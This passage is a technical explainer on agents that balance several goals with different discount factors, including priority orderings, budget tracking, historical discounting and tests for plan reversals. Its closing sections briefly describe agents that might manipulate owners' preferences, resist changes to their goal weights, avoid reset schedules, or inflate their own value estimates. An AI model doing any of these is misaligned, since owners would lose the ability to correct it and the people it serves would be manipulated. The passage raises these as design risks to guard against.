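Designs that carry out the first day's preferences tend to get higher totals because the scoring starts on that day. Someone who takes over the agent a year later might reasonably prefer a design with a lower total.

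### One discount factor for every goal

Giving both goals the same discount factor stops the reversals but changes the agent's aim. With γ = 0.9 for both, always playing beats always working 5.0 to 3.0, and a lower shared factor doesn't change that order.

Raising the play goal's discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 causes part of the trouble, because it also makes always playing worth five times as much. A designer could correct for this by cutting the reward for playing from 0.5 to 0.1 a day. The agent would then always work, but it still wouldn't play once and then work, because its situation never changes and, with a single discount factor, it has no reason to treat the first day differently. Always working is worth 0.2 less than the best plan.

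A common factor is therefore safest when the original factors were only a convenience for training, because replacing them then overrides nobody's preferences.

### Putting one goal first

Under strict priority, the agent does as well as it can on one goal and uses the other only to choose between plans that are equally good for the first. If work has priority, the agent never plays, because every day of play slightly reduces how well it does on the work goal. It would even turn down a day of play worth 1,000 to avoid losing 0.3 on the work goal.

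Ranking goals by priority works better when the more important goal can be met in several ways. The robot with one parcel can keep its battery charged forever in many ways, so a planner that puts the battery first can still use the delivery goal to choose among them. The robot charges, then delivers at step 3, and both goals reach an acceptable level.

Bahmani and colleagues show that a priority ordering is also right in the long run when an agent maximises the sum of several people's discounted rewards. The rewards of the most patient person, who has the largest discount factor, eventually dominate the sum, so from some step onwards the agent can put them first and use the others' rewards to break ties, in order of patience.

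Following it from the start can have drawbacks, as with the hotel Alice and Bob own. Alice is more patient and wants to expand at once.

| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Strict priority for Alice gives the lowest total in the table. The best compromise is to wait two years, which neither owner would choose alone.

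### Limiting what one goal can cost another

A designer can also let the agent play as long as the value from work stays at or above 2.7. Always working is worth 3.0, so the agent can lose up to 0.3 by playing. Playing on the first day loses the full 0.3, so the agent has to work from then on.

This works only if the limit counts from a fixed date. If the count restarts every day, the plan "play today, then always work" is worth 2.7 to the work goal every morning, so the limit always allows it. The agent then plays every day without making a plan that breaks the limit.

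To prevent this, the agent can store its remaining allowance. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that subtracts each cost from the remaining allowance and divides the result by γ to express it in the next day's terms. If the agent plays on the first day, its allowance becomes (0.3 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0. If it works, its allowance grows to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, because a day of play counts for less when it comes later.

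An equivalent approach is to record what the agent has already achieved. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that a policy meets the original requirement exactly when the amount achieved so far plus the worst-case expected amount still to come reaches the original bound.

In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), Feinberg and Shwartz studied problems in which the goals and limits have different discount factors. They proved that if any policy can meet the limits, there is a best one that eventually becomes stationary and stops choosing at random. Before that, it may depend on the step number and choose at random, but randomisation adds no more extra actions than there are limits.

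For example, suppose work must be worth at least 2.5, which gives an allowance of 0.5. Playing on the first day uses 0.3, leaving 0.2, but playing on the second would use 0.27. With this one limit, the agent makes one random choice. It should therefore play on the second day with a probability of about 74% (0.2/0.27) and work on every later day.

This gives play an average value of 0.69. A stationary policy that meets the same limit has to keep choosing at random forever, playing with a probability of at most one sixth each day, which gives play a value of at most 0.17. In *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors*, Feinberg and Shwartz later published a practical algorithm for minimising one discounted cost while limiting another with a different discount factor.

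The designer still has to choose the limit. A limit of 2.7 happens to produce the plan with the highest total, but a limit of 3.0 would forbid play altogether, and 0 would allow it forever.

### When a limit depends on what might have happened

Limits usually apply to an average over all possible outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines when maximising a single reward can express a goal. It shows that goals with limits of this kind can violate independence, the condition that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better.

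The same problem can arise with the work-and-play numbers. Suppose the agent has to work every day if a coin lands heads and may choose if it lands tails, and that work must be worth at least 2.7 on average.

| Plan for tails | Work if tails | Average work | Average play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play once, then work | 2.70 | 2.85 | 0.25 |
| Play twice, then work | 2.43 | 2.715 | 0.375 |

Without the coin toss, only the plan to play once would meet the limit. With the toss, the plan to play twice if the coin lands on tails also meets it, so the agent should follow that plan. It plays on the second day only because it would have been working if the coin had landed on heads. If it forgot about the toss and applied the same limit to its remaining choices, it would play only once.

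This problem is less serious when the average describes an actual outcome. A company with 1,000 such agents may care only about their total work, and about half of them will get heads. Mertens and colleagues make a similar distinction between a company that processes many videos a day, for which average performance matters, and a patient who has a treatment once.

Average limits also provide little protection in individual cases, as *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out for budgets on single requests. If half of an agent's requests use 100 units of budget and half use 1,900, the agent meets an average limit of 1,000 even though half of its requests use nearly twice that.

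A designer can instead require every run to meet the limit. The agent then has to play only once after tails, whatever would have happened after heads. But it must also reject any plan with even a tiny chance of breaking the limit, however much the plan would gain. Limiting the probability of a violation is less strict, though the designer then has to choose an acceptable probability.

### Letting early preferences expire

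If the agent stores its allowance or updates its weights to stay consistent, the first day's preferences govern every later choice. Pitis describes this as a dictatorship of the first period. It is a problem when people change their minds, or when the agent outlasts the people who set its goals.

Giving every later decision-maker some weight doesn't fully solve this. If there are infinitely many of them, their weights have to shrink for the total to stay finite, so a finite group at the start holds nearly all the influence. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten decision-makers hold 99.9% of the influence.

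Another approach is to choose the stationary policy with the best value averaged over all the states and actions it leads to in the long run. In the example, that policy always works and is worth 3.0. But playing on the first day would raise the first decision-maker's value to 3.2 and leave everybody else's unchanged, so there is no good reason to forbid it. Pitis notes the known conflict that no method can both treat every generation equally and accept every change that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

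One of the two compromises he suggests is *N-step commitment*, in which the agent follows a consistent plan for N steps, then resets its weights and makes a new plan. In the work-and-play example, the agent plays on the first day of each period and works on the rest.

| Length of commitment | Value from the first day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 |
| 5 days | 2.78 |
| 10 days | 3.04 |
| 30 days | 3.19 |
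| No reset | 3.20 |

Judged from the first day, commitments of nine days or more are better than always working. The first decision-maker values the distant future so little that it loses almost nothing by handing it over. Once the agent has played for one day and worked for the next 25, the first decision-maker has already received more than always working would have provided, whatever happens afterwards.

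The resets are deliberate breaks in consistency, so the agent may have a reason to avoid them. Under a ten-day commitment, cancelling all resets would raise the value as judged from the first day from 3.04 to 3.20. A designer should therefore keep the reset schedule out of the agent's control.

### Letting early preferences fade

Pitis's other compromise, *historical discounting*, replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. After each step, the agent updates the weight on each goal as follows:

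new weight = η × (old weight × γ/γ_c) + (1 − η) × fresh weight.

Here γ is the goal's own discount factor, γ_c is the combined discount factor, and the fresh weight is the weight the current decision-maker would give the goal. The number η (eta) is between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the past the agent keeps. The agent follows its first plan exactly when η = 1 and plans from scratch at every step when η = 0.

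Suppose γ_c is 0.9 and the fresh weights are always 1. The weight on work then stays at 1. With η = 0.95, the weight on play falls to 0.95 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.05, or about 0.58, after one day. Playing now counts for 0.29 and working for 0.30, so the agent works, and it works on every later day because the weight on play keeps falling. The agent plays for exactly one day at any η above 0.9. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for at least two days before starting work, and below 0.6 it plays forever.

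The weight on play never falls below about 0.106 when η = 0.95, whereas it approaches zero under full consistency. After ten updates, a fully consistent agent would turn down the unexpected opportunity to earn 100 from play and do an ordinary day's work instead. An agent with η = 0.95 accepts because it values the opportunity at about 10.7 and the work at 0.3.

Pitis also tested the method with changing preferences. Over the first ten steps, a more patient goal that rewards only occasional play gradually replaces the original play goal. The table shows the best behaviour for several values of η and how much that behaviour is worth under the first step's preferences.

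| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first decision-maker gets 97% of the best possible value, and later ones eventually get the occasional play they want, which they never get at η = 1.

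Research on fairness has produced a similar idea. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes reducing the weight of past benefits when an agent decides who gets something next. This also limits how large the totals the agent tracks can grow. If a person can receive at most 1 unit per step and older benefits shrink by 10% at each step, their total never exceeds 10, however long the agent runs. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) mentions a rolling window as another option, for societies that don't want an allocation from ten years ago to affect decisions today.

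None of these methods determines how quickly the past should lose its influence on the agent. A loan or a promise may need to remain binding for decades, but last month's choice of household chores probably doesn't. An agent may therefore need different values of η for different commitments.

### Average reward instead of discounting

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies agents that maximise their long-run average reward while keeping another average within a limit. The designer doesn't need to choose a deadline or a discount factor. This approach suits continuing tasks such as wireless transmission, where an operator might minimise average power use while limiting average delay.

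Maximizing average reward alone doesn't make the agent divide its time between work and play. Playing earns 0.5 a day and working earns 0.3, so the agent always plays, just as it does with a common discount factor. Setting a minimum average for work is more useful. If work must earn at least 0.27 a day on average, the agent can play one day in ten indefinitely.

Yu and colleagues point out that a limit on a discounted total may not enforce the corresponding limit on the average. Suppose again that work must have a discounted value of 2.7 from the first day. An agent could meet this limit by working for the first 22 days, which are worth 2.70, and then playing forever. Its long-run average for work would be zero. If the play goal had γ = 0.95 instead of 0.5, the agent would prefer this plan to playing once at the start, because the play would be worth 3.24 instead of 0.5.

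A limit on the long-run average has the opposite weakness. It doesn't prevent the agent from playing for the first thousand days, because those days don't affect the average. A designer who cares about both the early days and the long run may need both kinds of limit.

Yu and colleagues' method reduces this weakness by keeping a running total of violations. With a limit of 0.27 a day, each day of play adds 0.27 to the total and each day of work subtracts 0.03, so it takes nine days of work to offset one day of play. The agent receives a penalty when the total rises and regains the lost reward when the total falls. The penalty per unit increases as the total grows, up to a maximum.

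They prove that, under certain conditions, the total debt is very likely to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, so the debt per step shrinks towards zero. The total reward lost while learning has a similar bound. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and requires the designer to know how much room the limit leaves.

### Acceptable levels instead of the highest score

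A designer can also require only an acceptable level of each goal. Suppose play has to be worth at least 0.1 and work at least 2.5. A policy that plays with a fixed probability between 10% and 16% every day meets both requirements. Since the policy is stationary, it meets them from any starting date, so the agent needs no record of the past and restarting it does no harm. If it plays 10% of the time, its total is 2.80, which is 0.4 less than the best plan's.

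But the agent has to keep to that policy. If it can choose any acceptable plan each morning, it may always choose "play today, then work forever", which gives play 0.5 and work 2.7. Acceptable levels alone don't prevent reversals, because the agent can still choose badly among acceptable plans.

Some standards also depend on the agent's past choices. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example from earlier research in which an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and must choose a different action in each state. No reward that depends only on the present state and action can express this requirement, because which action is acceptable in one state depends on the choice in the other. Adding suitable information about past choices to the state solves the problem.

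Acceptable levels work badly when the agent can trade a large failure on one for a small improvement on another. Mertens and colleagues scored monthly exposure to toxic substances with a smooth curve. An employee's score is 0.5 at a dose of 400 units, 0.12 at 500 and 0.02 at 600. Raising one employee's dose from 600 to 1,000 therefore lowers that employee's score by less than 0.02, while reducing another's from 500 to 400 raises the other's score by 0.38. This may help explain why their agent gave the least skilled employee so much of the dangerous work.

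A strict limit for each person would rule that out. If no schedule could meet all the limits, the agent would have to report this.

### Learning methods that ignore the date

A learning method can give each goal its own discount factor and still be unable to find the best plan. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate discount factors for problems such as recommending videos, where a platform may want more viewing time and comments but fewer dislikes. The designer repeats the training with different weights on the goals to explore the possible compromises. In tests on a large video-recommendation dataset, the method did better than earlier ones.

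But the method searches only for stationary policies. For work and play, changing the weights can't make up for this.

| Policy | Play | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Plays 10% of days at random | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| Plays 50% of days at random | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Plays once, then always works | 0.50 | 2.70 |

No stationary policy gives both goals as much as the plan in the last row, so a designer who looked only at stationary policies would overestimate how much the goals conflict.

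The best stationary policy isn't necessarily easier to find, either. Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even with only two people who receive the same rewards, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. If the policy can count steps, they can find the best one in polynomial time, as long as the discount factors aren't extremely close together. In their tests, the computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

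Adding the step number to the agent's observations is therefore an easy improvement. *Decoupling Time and Risk* reports a related result for hyperbolic discounting, where an agent that accounted for elapsed time learned faster and earned more reward than Fedus and colleagues' time-inconsistent agent.

### Practical steps

Before choosing a design, a developer should write down each goal's horizon and start date, and the reason for its discount factor. For example, telling a robot to "keep the battery healthy" could mean until tonight's charge or for the robot's whole working life. If the robot must arrive by a certain time, the developer should specify that deadline explicitly instead of relying on discounting, which also rewards the robot for arriving earlier than anyone needs.

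The agent should then keep a record of how its past choices affect what it can or should do next, such as the remaining budget, the amount of unfinished work or the current weight on each goal. This record has to survive restarts. A language-model agent may begin each session without its earlier conversations, so a budget recorded only in the conversation would reset each time. It is safer to store the record outside the model and supply it at the start of each session.

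If the agent divides its work into subtasks, each subtask's score should include an exit value, which estimates how good a state the subtask leaves behind. For a delivery, this could depend on the charge left in the battery, and for a coding task, on how easily somebody can extend the program. The developer should check that the agent can't raise the estimate without improving the state.

Designers also have to decide who may revise the weights. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, want agents that keep learning after deployment to be able to revise their trade-offs between delays, risks and competing goals as priorities change. But an agent that can influence those priorities may benefit from doing so. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) warns that a group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, which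 could give an AI system a reason to manipulate people. For example, a robot with two owners might score higher if it persuaded one to want what the other wanted.

Judging every plan by the current weights removes this incentive, but it can give the agent a reason to block later changes to them. The owners therefore need to be able to change the weights without any influence from the agent, and to keep a log of who changed them and when.

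Finally, developers should test for plan reversals by asking the agent for a complete plan, letting it take the first step in a setting without surprises, and asking again. If the rest of the plan has changed even though the agent has learned nothing new, its way of combining goals may be inconsistent, or its planning may be unreliable. Repeating the test from the same starting conditions helps to distinguish the two causes, since random planning errors should vary from run to run. Some tests should include a restart between the two plans, because an agent that normally keeps its goal weights up to date may lose them when it shuts down.

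An agent can follow its plan and still handle its goals badly. For example, a robot might plan to make a delivery immediately, do so, and run out of power at the customer's door. Developers who test whether an agent follows its plan should therefore also check whether another plan would have met every goal acceptably. If one exists, they can repeat the task with the same horizon for every goal, then with a value assigned to the battery's final charge, to see which change makes the robot choose that plan.
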